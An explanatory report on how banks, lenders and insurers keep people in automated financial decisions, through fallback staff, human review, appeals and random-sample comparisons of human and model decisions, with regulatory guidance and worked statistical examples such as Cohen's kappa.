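# Human fallback and human-versus-AI comparison as monitoring for automated financial decisions

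## Automated financial decisions and the roles people keep in them

Banks, insurers and payment firms use models to decide whom to lend to, what to charge for insurance, which claims to pay and which card payments to block. A decision about a customer or transaction is automated if a model makes it and it takes effect without a person deciding the case. Some of these models are scorecards that add up points for a few facts about an applicant. Others are machine-learning systems that find patterns in very large sets of past cases. Human fallback and human-versus-AI comparison are safeguards for automated decisions, and both depend on the same staff. A firm keeps trained people deciding some cases, regularly compares their decisions with the model's, and relies on those people to take over if the model fails.

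AI is now common in finance. A 2026 survey of 196 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's main financial regulators, found that 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that the mix of respondents and the survey's scope differed between rounds, so the increase is approximate. In the 2024 round, only 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024).

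### A car loan, from dealer to decision

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. It is unusually easy to observe in American car lending. Lenders that sell the public bonds backed by their car loans must file data on each of those loans with the securities regulator, including whether a person or an automated system underwrote it. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, used those filings and lenders' prospectuses to describe the steps an application goes through.

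About nine in ten American car loans begin at a dealership. The dealer's finance agent records the buyer's address, income, housing costs and Social Security number, and can send the application to several lenders. Each lender generally pulls a credit report, which usually includes a FICO score (a three-digit summary of how the person has handled past debts). Many lenders also compute their own score. An automated system then assesses the application on combinations of the scores, the loan size relative to the car's value, the monthly payment and total debts relative to income, and the car's type, age and mileage.

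Suppose a buyer with a clean credit record and a steady income wants to borrow $27,000 for a $30,000 car, a loan-to-value ratio of 90%. The lender's automated system would probably approve the loan. It would probably decline the application if the same buyer had missed several payments, carried heavy debts and wanted to borrow more than the price of the car. No one at the lender reads the application in either case.

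Applications that are neither approved nor declined automatically go to a credit analyst. Some have terms outside the limits for automatic approval but not bad enough for an automatic decline. Others have missing or contradictory data, such as a Social Security number that does not match the address. The analyst uses the lender's written guidelines, the credit report, the debt and payment ratios, any history the applicant has with the lender, and professional judgment, and may call the dealer to clarify a doubtful entry. For example, a bankruptcy stays on a credit report for seven to ten years, and an analyst may see that it still lowers the score of someone whose finances recovered long ago. The analyst can also ask for proof when an applicant states an income that is implausible for the job.

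Khoei notes that analysts do not see all the factors behind the system's recommendation. This makes their decisions partly independent of the model's, but not fully, because an analyst who receives a file already knows that the system did not approve it outright.

The analyst can approve, decline, or approve on conditions such as a co-signer, a bigger down payment, or a cheaper car. The dealer then gets the answer electronically. An approval is not always final. Under Ally's *Underwriting Policies & Provisions* (2025), one large car lender's rules for dealers, approvals can come with stipulations, and the lender can reject the application or make the dealer buy the contract back if information is inaccurate.

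### Fraud alerts, insurance claims and chatbots

Card payments happen too quickly for an analyst to study each one. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that monitor transactions in real time and alert the firm to unusual ones, which the firm then reviews and approves or rejects. The usefulness of the reviewers' work therefore depends on the quality of the alerts. HSBC estimates that its tool for detecting money laundering, a task closely related to fraud detection, finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its predecessor while raising 60% fewer alerts. Nobody reviews a payment that raises no alert, whereas a lender's analysts do see a band of borderline applicants.

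In insurance claims, the output is often an amount. Some insurers use AI to estimate the cost of damage to a property. The model's estimate can differ from a human assessor's by $200 or by $20,000, so a firm comparing the two has to decide how large a gap counts as a disagreement. Insurance underwriting varies more than car lending. A life policy may need only a short questionnaire, while cover for a ship's cargo can involve many reports on the vessel, the inventory and the shipping contract.

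Generative AI that deals with customers produces text, with no fixed list of possible answers. The simplest chatbots explain a product, while some advanced ones can carry out a loan application from start to finish, Crisanto and colleagues report. In late 2024 they found firms still wary of putting generative AI in front of customers or using it for high-risk work. In 2026 British firms were still cautious, even as the technology spread. Of the 105 firms that answered the regulators' detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents, meaning software that can carry out tasks in several steps on its own. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. About 16% used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including those that planned to in the coming year. No more than 9% used or planned to use them to execute trades, start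 payments or approve outcomes for customers, DIGIT reports. These figures cover agents, not older scoring models like the one in the car-loan example, which lenders have let approve borrowers unaided for years.

### The roles people keep

Once a model is making decisions, a firm can still use people in several ways, which differ in the cases a person sees.

People can keep deciding some cases after a model is deployed, and the fraction they decide is the human share. A lender can select these cases by rule, as with referrals to an analyst, or at random. The selection method strongly affects any comparison between people and the model, because analysts who receive only referrals see unusual and borderline cases. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how they would have handled the straightforward applicants whom the model approves.

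A firm can require a person to approve every output before it takes effect, which is called human-in-the-loop. That person may override the model by replacing its recommendation with another decision. This is in principle the tightest form of control, but it is also the one whose workload grows in proportion to the number of customers.

Reviewing flagged cases is lighter work and is common in fraud teams. The model, or a rule applied to its output, selects the cases, so the reviewer never sees a transaction that the model gets confidently wrong and does not flag.

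Appeals bring in a person after the decision, when a customer objects. They can correct an unjust decline, but they are a poor way to find mistaken approvals, because a borrower whom the model should have declined has no reason to complain.

Lastly, people can stand by as the fallback, which takes over when a model is switched off or cannot be trusted. An older model or a pause in decisions can also serve as the fallback. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022) sets out the views of a group of practitioners and academics, who urged firms to plan the fallback before a model goes live. For a model that reads numbers off customers' documents, for example, a firm would need to know whether it could still process customers that day if the model broke, whether it had enough staff to do the job by hand, and whether it had another model to switch to.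 Because retraining the broken model is slow and may need a long internal approval, the group recommended keeping a simple backup to run in the meantime.

One employee may fill several of these roles in a week, but writing "we keep humans involved" in a firm's policy explains little about which roles they have. Crisanto and colleagues suggest that firms' governance frameworks might need to specify the human role.

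### Drift, and why errors surface late

Even if no one changes a model, it can become less accurate after launch because of drift, a change over time in the applicants or in how their features relate to outcomes. The members of the Bank of England's forum use "data drift" for inputs that differ from those in training, "model drift" for the loss of performance when the relationship between inputs and outputs changes, and "concept drift" for changes in the outcome that the model predicts.

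The mix of applicants can change. Suppose a lender trained its model on people buying new cars from franchised dealers and then signs up a chain of used-car lots, whose customers have shorter credit histories and less steady incomes. The economics of lending haven't changed, but the model's estimates for these applicants rest on little evidence because people like them were rare in its training data.

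During the pandemic, American relief programmes let borrowers postpone payments and sent households money, and credit scores rose for reasons that had little to do with how reliably people would repay once the help ended. Khoei describes the scores as temporarily inflated. A borrower who scored 680 in 2019 might have scored 710 in 2021 without being any more likely to repay. A model trained on earlier loans would still treat 710 as it had before and understate the risk. Insurers face the same problem when a new disease appears and their models still price policies on the old pattern of illness.

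A lender can spot the used-car customers within days by comparing this month's applications with last year's. The inflated scores are harder to catch because each application looks normal, or even good, and the lender can measure the damage only when borrowers stop paying.

Loan defaults can take years to appear. In a sample of 4.45 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022, which Khoei assembled to study underwriting in the pandemic, 1.2% had defaulted within 12 months, 2.9% within 24 and 4.7% within 36. After one year, a lender would have seen only about a quarter of the defaults it would see after three, and more may follow because the average loan in the sample ran for 68 months. A lender that reviews a new model on its first anniversary would have seen an even smaller share, because only the loans from the model's first days would be a full year old.

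The same delay holds up retraining, because adapting a model to new conditions requires repayment records from after the change. Khoei gives this as one reason car lenders could not promptly adjust their systems when the pandemic struck.

Lenders never observe repayment for many of the applications they decide. Ally decided 15.5 million applications in 2025 and lent consumers $43.7 billion for cars. At about $31,000 a loan, the average in Khoei's sample, that is about 1.4 million loans. This crude estimate implies that Ally has no repayment record for roughly nine in ten applications, either because it declined them or because the buyer did not take its loan. Statisticians call the problem "selective labels" when the missing outcomes belong to declined applicants.

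Banks often find out whether a decision was right sooner in card fraud than in lending. Cardholders tend to notice a payment they did not make when they check their account, and a bank that has blocked a payment can ask the customer whether it was genuine. A lender has no comparable question to ask a declined borrower. Some fraud stays hidden for longer, such as a loan taken out under an invented identity, which at first looks like any other default. Still, a fraud team can often tell within weeks whether a model has gone wrong, while a car lender may wait a year or two for an equally clear answer.

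### How far lenders have automated

Lenders in much the same market differ widely in how much of their underwriting they automate. Across Khoei's sample, an automated system underwrote 84% of the loans. Capital One, CarMax, Ford Credit, Exeter Finance, Hyundai Capital, Mercedes-Benz Financial and World Omni relied on automation almost entirely. Ally, American Honda Finance, BMW, GM Financial, Nissan, Santander, Toyota and Volkswagen mixed automated and manual underwriting, and Fifth Third Bank underwrote every loan manually. Even similar firms differed, with Nissan's lending arm deciding more than half of its loans manually while GM's relied much more on its automated system. The overall split hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, despite better technology and a pandemic, which suggests settled policy more than an unfinished transition.

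Khoei attributes the differences to a trade-off. Automation is fast and cheap at volume. Manual review costs more, but it lets lenders consider information from the dealer and handle complicated packages of loan, insurance and service contract. Some lenders also believe that people cope better when economic conditions change. Before the pandemic, borrowers at the fully automated lenders had an average credit score of 757, compared with 735 at the mixed ones, so the lower default rates at the automated lenders don't show that automation makes better decisions.

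Outside car lending, Upstart, an American marketplace that arranges mostly personal loans for banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of its loans were fully automated in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Like Khoei's percentages, this figure counts only loans made. Both exclude applications that a system rejected by itself, so neither gives the automated share of all decisions.

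Firms' monitoring of AI has not kept pace with their adoption of it. DIGIT notes that 94% of the British firms that answered the detailed survey in 2026 had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. Some advocates want people to keep deciding some cases, especially while a model is new. They argue that these decisions provide a check on the model long before loan defaults can be counted, and that the practice keeps people able to take over. Critics reply that human judgment is a questionable and expensive standard, and that firms should judge a model by what happens to its customers and loans, and monitor the whole process in which it works.

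## The case for keeping people deciding some cases

On 19 August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, told all of them that they should take a human-in-the-loop approach in the early stage of deploying generative AI that deals with customers. People should "retain control in the decision-making process" and make sure that the model's outputs are accurate and not misleading. The circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers uses such as chatbots, tailored products, targeted marketing and automated advice on investments and insurance. The HKMA worries that generative models are hard to explain and can produce realistic statements that are false or incomplete, so their mistakes could affect customers more than those of older systems.

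The HKMA put this request under validation, which means checking that a model does what the bank intends. An employee who approves a chatbot's answers therefore helps test the model as well as protect the customer. The HKMA also mentioned human-in-the-loop under fairness, as one way to find and remove bias.

In the same early stage, the HKMA says banks should let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene in a decision, "at their discretion as far as practicable". A bank that cannot offer an opt-out should at least let customers request a review. The HKMA will also accept other measures with the same effect as an opt-out.

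The circular does not set a percentage of cases for people to decide or a length for the early stage, and it includes no statistical comparison of staff and model. While the early stage lasts, its human-in-the-loop control is stricter than keeping people on some cases, because a person stands between every output and the customer. A bank that later wants to relax this control must decide for itself what evidence would justify doing so. One obvious source is a record of how often employees changed the model's drafts, and why. Regular comparison of staff and model would be a natural extension of the circular, but the HKMA did not argue for it there.

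Shen described the Hong Kong regulators' guidelines on generative AI as non-binding in the *South China Morning Post* when the circular came out, but banks still have reason to take them seriously. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement, told a 2026 conference that the authority would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a problem with the bank's internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

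The HKMA has added to the circular since 2024, apparently without replacing it. HKMA (2025), a letter to banks about its trials of generative AI, introduced guidance on evaluating outputs and monitoring systems in use. On 15 October 2026 the authority published a broader framework called "ART", which stands for accountability, resilience and trust (Compliance Week, *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI*, 2026). 卢 (2026) writes in the Chinese-language news report *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* that over 60% of the uses in the latest trials explored AI agents, and that an HKMA deputy chief executive listed effective human oversight among banks' needs. The report mentions no change to the 2024 circular, and the HKMA's online register has listed the circular as current, so its advice on the early stage probably still stands.

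### Other supervisors

Singapore's approach is broader but less specific about early deployment. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so they cover the credit-scoring models that Hong Kong's circular on generative AI leaves out. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet some of the expectations from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the expectations with the 2028 deadline are controls over a model's life cycle and the staff and systems needed to run those controls.

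The draft guidelines that MAS put out for consultation in November 2025 included human oversight among their life-cycle controls. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* describes the draft as a complement to MAS's existing principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. Under the draft, AI that makes credit or underwriting decisions would face stricter standards of human oversight and testing than less consequential AI, according to Bird & Bird's law firm summary, *Singapore*. The final guidelines are supervisory expectations, not law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it judges how risky the firm is. Firms may tailor their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

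An earlier MAS paper was closer to Hong Kong's idea of an early stage. According to Mondaq's summary, MAS described banks as limiting generative AI for now to helping staff, with no direct customer contact, and requiring human oversight of the AI's decisions.

Jersey, a small financial centre in the Channel Islands, has some of the most concrete advice on fallback. Jersey FSC's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026) creates no new requirements, but it suggests that firms using AI with a high impact maintain an explicit fallback or manual override, get independent validation of the model, and have enough people with the skills to oversee it. Whether a use counts as high-impact depends partly on how easily the firm could reverse a mistake. For example, a wrongful decline that loses someone a house purchase is harder to put right than a spelling mistake in a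 letter.

Two of the regulator's fictional cases include a role for human reviewers. In one, a firm relies on an outside AI service to read new customers' documents. The service goes down and stops flagging signs of money laundering, but the firm keeps accepting customers as usual. The regulator's suggested remedies include pausing or limiting new accounts, or having staff review the documents by hand. In the other case, criminals change their methods and a fraud model gradually becomes less effective, which the firm discovers only after a serious fraud. The regulator suggests tracking both missed frauds and false alarms, setting thresholds for escalation, and increasing human review when performance drops. Simple rules could also take over from the model. A firm can increase human review at short notice only if it already has reviewers, which the advice implicitly assumes.

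In its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, the European Banking Authority expects lenders that use automated models to keep overrides and escalation procedures within their ordinary credit process. Banks must make every effort to comply, and national supervisors must follow the guidelines or explain why they do not. In 2021 BaFin, the German financial supervisor, published principles on algorithms that called for "putting the human in the loop" when firms interpret and use a model's results, and for contingency measures in case an algorithm fails. It offered them as a basis for discussion, so they do not bind firms. In India, a committee appointed by the central bank recommended in 2025 that lenders include AI failures in their continuity plans, set up fallbacks and rehearse them in drills. These recommendations bind lenders only if the central bank turns them into rules.

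In the Bank of England forum's report, British practitioners advised planning a fallback before launch, but this was also not binding. British banks and insurers do have a binding duty to keep their important services running through disruption, within limits they set in advance, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. But these rules don't specify who or what must do the work, so a firm can meet them with a second model or a spare data centre. The texts that call for people to make or check decisions in a model's early days are mostly guidance.

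### Why a new model should start with people

The most immediate reason to keep people deciding some cases is that a live case can differ from anything in the firm's tests. Before launch, a bank might test a chatbot on 2,000 prepared questions. A customer then asks whether she can suspend her loan payments during parental leave, and the chatbot describes a payment holiday that the bank does not offer. An employee who checks the answer can correct it before the customer relies on it, and the bank can add the question to its tests. In lending, dealers and applicants may also change their behaviour once they notice what gets applications approved. An analyst who phones a dealer about a doubtful income can discover changes that a test on old applications would miss.

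People also provide a benchmark before loan outcomes are known. In Khoei's car loans, only about a quarter of the defaults seen after three years had happened in the first year, whereas an analyst can give a second opinion in less than a day. Suppose a lender starts accepting applications from a chain of used-car lots, and has both its model and its analysts assess the first 200 applications. If the model would approve 150 and the analysts 110, the lender knows within a week that the two treat these customers differently. It doesn't know which is right, since the analysts may be too cautious about an unfamiliar kind of borrower, but it has a reason to review the applications they disagree on while it has made few of these loans. The comparison matters even more for declined applicants. The lender will never see whether they would have repaid, so a person's opinion may be the only evidence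 it gets that the model was wrong to decline them.

A gradual start limits the harm from a fault nobody has found yet. Suppose a lender receives 20,000 applications a month, and on 3% of them its new model makes a mistake that its staff would not have made. If the lender needs two months to find the fault, a model deciding every case will make 1,200 such mistakes in that time, while one deciding a tenth of the cases will make 120. This reduction assumes that the staff don't share the model's error and that the lender finds the fault equally fast either way. Finding it can take longer with a gradual start, because the lender has fewer of the model's decisions to learn from. Shadow running, in which the model assesses every case but only the person's decision takes effect, avoids this problem, but the lender must pay staff to decide every case.

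Analysts learn what a sound application looks like by reading many ordinary ones. If they see only the odd and contradictory files that the model refers to them, experienced analysts may lose their feel for the normal case, and new ones may never acquire it. A lender can cut the human share at any time with little preparation, but it needs months or years to rebuild a team after its members have left, which is a strong argument for automating slowly. A lender that automates everything and then changes its mind has lost both its fallback and the people whose decisions it could have compared with the model's.

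A skilled team may still lack standby capacity, which depends on having enough people, working systems and permission to decide. Suppose people decide 5% of a lender's 1,000 daily applications, or 50 a day. If the model fails, they might temporarily double that to 100 by working overtime and dropping other tasks. The other 900 applications must wait or go to a simpler backup model. A small team is therefore better suited to handling urgent and doubtful cases than to replacing the model. We would need evidence from actual failures to know whether teams can manage even that under pressure.

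Some of these reasons weaken as a model performs well over time. The need to test the model on live cases and limit unknown harm justifies having people decide a large share of cases at launch, and a much smaller share after the model has handled a wide range of customers well. These two reasons regain their strength when the firm retrains or replaces the model, or offers it to a new group of customers. A bank whose chatbot runs on a supplier's model may return to launch conditions several times a year if the supplier keeps releasing new versions. The human benchmark loses some of its value as loans mature and the firm can count defaults, but it remains useful for declined applicants and for spotting drift.

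The need to maintain skill and standby capacity lasts for as long as the firm intends people to be its fallback. Meeting it takes fewer cases than a launch does, but they must be varied enough to keep staff in practice. Together, these reasons support a human share of decisions that starts high, falls as evidence accumulates and then stays above zero. A firm with a well-tested backup model could do without people on standby and perhaps give them fewer cases. Advocates also have to assume that people's decisions are good enough to serve as a check, and critics dispute this assumption most.

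### Human review as a customer's right

All of these reasons treat human decisions as a way to make the firm's decisions better or safer. A separate argument is that customers are entitled to a hearing. Someone refused a loan by a machine may have circumstances that the data didn't capture, and should be able to explain them to a person who can change the result. On this view, human review is needed however accurate the model becomes. Even if it were right about 999 applicants in 1,000, all 1,000 would be entitled to a hearing.

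Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception may therefore decide applications without a person reviewing each one, but it must let the customer obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

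A court ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score, it gave her only the score and a general outline of the method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

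The court wanted to close a gap in who must explain a refusal to the customer. If only the bank's final refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain it but might not know how the score was produced, and the bureau that did know would owe the customer no explanation of the decision. The ruling concerns a score that one company supplies to another, but its reasoning also bears on a lender whose analysts see an in-house score and follow it almost every time. Counting those cases as human decisions would be legally doubtful, and it would be useless for comparing human and automated decisions, because the analysts' agreement with the score would show little about whether the score was right.

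The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law in February 2026, lets firms make significant decisions by purely automated means in many more situations, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell customers about such decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and still provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as purely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so it probably still counts if an employee just clicks "approve" on whatever the model recommends.

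The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems whether or not a customer complains. It classifies AI as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, or if it assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias. The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The act does not require people to decide any particular fraction of applications.

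These laws make it difficult for a lender in Europe to have no competent reviewers. But they don't give the lender a good sample for judging its model, because customers choose which cases the reviewers see. The same is true of Hong Kong's opt-out. Customers who ask for a person may be older, have more complicated finances or distrust chatbots, so the bank's results with them could differ from its results with everyone else even if staff and model were equally good.

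### Why appeals cannot replace a random sample

A firm cannot tell how many mistakes its model makes by counting successful appeals alone, even though it has to handle appeals anyway and each successful one is a mistake that someone has looked into. The number of successful appeals is the product of three things: how many people the model wrongly declined, what fraction of them appealed, and what fraction of those appeals the reviewers upheld. The firm observes only the product, so if it goes up, the model may have got worse, or more people may have appealed because the firm added an "ask for a person" button to its decline letters.

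Suppose a lender's model declines 4,000 applicants a month and 400 of these declines are wrong. Ten percent of the wrongly declined applicants appeal, as do 4% of the correctly declined ones. For simplicity, assume the reviewers get every appeal right. The lender receives 184 appeals and upholds 40. Then a fault leads the model to decline 400 more good applicants, all of them recent immigrants with short credit histories. Only 2% of them appeal, since most are unfamiliar with the process or assume the refusal was justified.

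| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Declined applicants | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Wrongly declined | 400 (10%) | 800 (18%) |
| Appeals | 184 | 192 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 48 |
| Errors expected in a random sample of 500 declines | 50 | 91 |

The number of wrong declines has doubled, but successful appeals have risen by only eight, which could easily happen by chance from one month to the next. In a random sample of 500 declines, reviewers would expect to find 91 errors instead of 50, a rise far too large to dismiss as luck. The sample works because every declined applicant is equally likely to be in it, whether or not they know their rights.

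The percentage of appeals that succeed is no better as an estimate of the model's error rate. Before the fault it is 22%, more than twice the true error rate of 10%, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. If a lender made appealing much easier, many more people with hopeless cases might appeal and push the percentage below the true rate, even if the model hadn't changed.

Appeals also miss nearly all mistaken approvals, so a lender's appeals could fall while its model approves far too many risky loans. Reviewers can catch this early only if their sample includes approved applications as well as declined ones. Card fraud is a partial exception, because customers tend to complain both when the bank blocks a genuine payment and when it lets a fraudulent one through.

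Appeals contain information that a random sample lacks. A customer can send a payslip, point out that a debt belongs to someone with the same name, or explain a missed payment, while a reviewer who rereads the original file sees only what the model saw. Appeals can also expose rare faults. If a data error affects one declined applicant in 2,000, a random sample of 500 declined applicants has only about a 22% chance of including anyone affected, but an applicant who notices the error in her own file may report it the same day.

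## Comparing human and model decisions on the same cases

When a lender's analysts and its model decide the same applications, any difference in their decisions cannot be due to one of them getting easier files. The reviewers in the appeals example did a limited version of this by checking a random sample of declined applicants. In a full comparison, reviewers also check approved applications, work without seeing the model's answers, and continue month after month so that the firm can notice a change.

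Some of the most detailed published results come from American life insurance. Many insurers offer accelerated underwriting, which lets applicants who appear healthy skip the medical exam and blood test. Few of these customers have died so far, so insurers know little about whether the quick decisions were sound. They therefore have underwriters reassess a random sample with fuller medical evidence. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) pooled 11 years of these checks, covering 30 programmes and more than 33,000 applicants. The underwriters chose the same risk class as the accelerated process in 81% of cases.

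The other 19% reflects more than differences between people and models. The underwriters often had lab results or doctors' records that the accelerated process lacked, and some accelerated decisions already involve an underwriter. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covered 30 American insurers, about 12% of applications were eligible for a fully automated decision, while 47% were eligible for an accelerated one with some human involvement. A lender can make a cleaner comparison by giving its analysts exactly the file that the model used.

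### Drawing the sample and hiding the model's answer

The lender first draws a random sample of all the cases the model decides. With 20,000 applications a month, it might draw 400, or 2%. Munich Re's *Random holdouts*, a guide for Canadian life insurers, recommends drawing only from applications that the system would have accepted after running all its rules. That suits accelerated underwriting, because applicants who don't qualify usually go to an underwriter anyway. A lender whose model declines people outright needs to include those people in the sample too.

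A lender can sample more heavily from a group it worries about, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of all applications. If the model approves 14,000 applications and declines 6,000, the lender might sample 200 from each group. Analysts might disagree with 10% of the sampled approvals and 25% of the sampled declines. The simple average is 17.5%, but approvals make up 70% of applications, so the estimated disagreement rate for all applications is 14.5%.

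In shadow running, either the human's or the model's decision can take effect, and life insurers use both arrangements. In a random holdout, the insurer pulls an application out of the quick process and the full underwriting decision takes effect. In a post-issue audit, the quick decision takes effect and an underwriter later checks it against medical records. Holdouts can stop a bad decision before it does harm, but they change who stays in the sample. Seeman and Herzog cite an average withdrawal rate of 10% among applicants selected for holdouts, and people who have hidden a health problem have the most reason to withdraw. An audit avoids these withdrawals, but the insurer has already issued the policy. A lender that audits decisions should settle in advance how it will handle mistakes. It can still offer a loan to someone it wrongly declined, but it may be unable to withdraw a loan it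 has paid out.

Shadow running before launch lets a firm test a model without affecting anyone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a trial in public rental assistance. In September 2022, a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while the existing process continued to decide who got help. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. Only 12 received rental assistance, so the model and the existing process were choosing different people. A lender would learn less from the same design, because it sees repayment only from people who get a loan.

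Banks also use parallel runs. One Hong Kong bank described in the HKMA's *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023) planned to run a card-fraud model alongside its existing operations before committing to it, and another spent six months trying out a model that ranks money-laundering alerts. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a protocol for recording work shared by people and AI agents, defines a "shadow" mode in which nobody receives the agent's output, followed by a "trial" mode in which people review every result. It lists agreement with human decisions among the evidence for moving an agent to the next mode, but leaves each firm to set the threshold.

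Reviewers should not see the model's score or decision, since people who see a model's answer tend to follow it. Other details can also reveal the decision. An interest rate offer in the file shows that the model approved the application, and reviewers can guess the decision if the sample arrives in a separate queue made up mostly of declines. Mixing the sampled cases into analysts' ordinary work makes the decision harder to guess and reduces the temptation to take more care than usual because it is a test.

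An analyst who phones a dealer about a doubtful income has information that the model didn't. The lender can record two decisions, one from the file alone and one after the call, and compare the first with the model's. Any difference between the analyst's two decisions shows the effect of the call.

Analysts should also record their reasons before they learn what the model decided. In Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, a follow-up to Seeman and Herzog's work, the most common reason for a different risk class was the applicant's build (height and weight). It usually moved people between neighbouring classes and cost little per case. Undisclosed medical history and substance use were less common but were the usual reasons for declining or postponing an application. An insurer that recorded only the disagreement rate might focus on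 the wrong problem.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The disagreement rate is the fraction of double-decided cases on which person and model reach different decisions. Here are the results for 1,000 applications:

| | Model approves | Model declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves | 600 | 50 | 650 |
| Person declines | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The person and the model agree on 850 of the 1,000 applications, or 85%, and disagree on the other 15%. Some of this agreement would occur even if the two decided independently of each other and of the applicants' merits. The person approves 65% of applications and the model 70%, so by chance both would approve 0.65 × 0.70, or 45.5%. Both would decline 0.35 × 0.30, or 10.5%, which brings chance agreement to 56%.

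Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is most useful when most cases get the same answer. Out of 10,000 card payments, a fraud analyst and a model might each block ten, with no payment in common. They would agree on 99.8% of payments but on none of the ones to block, and kappa would be about zero. Smaller gaps between raw agreement and kappa are common. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges of Unstructured* (2025), the language models closest to a human rater gave the same rating as the human 79% of the time, but kappa between the human and the models was only 0.34 to 0.44.

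Kappa has the opposite weakness when a firm compares groups of customers. If the 150 disagreements from the table were split in the same way, but the human and the model both approved 840 applications and both declined only 10, agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would fall to about 0.04. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports a similar result from a review of cancer patients' records. Two experts agreed 75% of the time on one set of 40 simple questions, but kappa was only 0.34 because the answer was usually "false". A lender that ranked its products by kappa could conclude that the model handled its safest product worst. Reporting all four counts from the table is better because readers can then calculate either measure.

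### Which way they disagree

In the example, 100 applications are approved only by the model and 50 only by the analysts. If both were equally lenient, the 150 disagreements would split about 75 to 75, with a standard deviation of about six. The actual split is about four standard deviations from even, so the model really is more lenient than the analysts.

When analysts and a credit model disagree on a case, they may only be using different risk thresholds. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, make a similar point about doctors, using data on Chinese doctors who assessed couples for risky pregnancies. Some doctors flagged almost every patient and others hardly any. Two doctors can judge a patient's risk equally well and still disagree, because one worries more about missing a problem and the other about raising a false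 alarm.

A lender can check how many disagreements come from the model's cut-off by raising it until the model approves 650 applications, as the analysts did. If the analysts had declined all 50 applications that drop out, disagreements fall from 150 to 100, with 50 in each direction. The 50 that disappear reflect how much risk the lender chooses to take. The remaining 100 are more interesting because the analysts and the model disagree about which applicants are safer.

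Disagreements also differ in their consequences. The lender risks a default when only the model approves an applicant, and may lose a good customer and treat someone unfairly when only the human reviewer approves. For life insurance, *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) calculates the cost of each disagreement as the extra death benefits the insurer should expect to pay, in today's money. In one example, accelerated underwriting puts a 35-year-old non-smoker who wants $250,000 of cover for 20 years in the best class, while full underwriting would choose the standard class, a mistake that costs $69. The same mistake could cost far more for an older person with a larger policy.

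Munich Re's data show that the agreement rate can be badly misleading without this step. Accelerated decisions matched 86% of audits and 77% of holdouts, yet the audits implied 15% more deaths than under full underwriting, compared with 12% more for the holdouts. Most disagreements in the holdouts were small, and the accelerated process had been too strict nine times as often as in the audits, which offset some of the cost. The audits found more people whom the insurer should have charged much more or declined.

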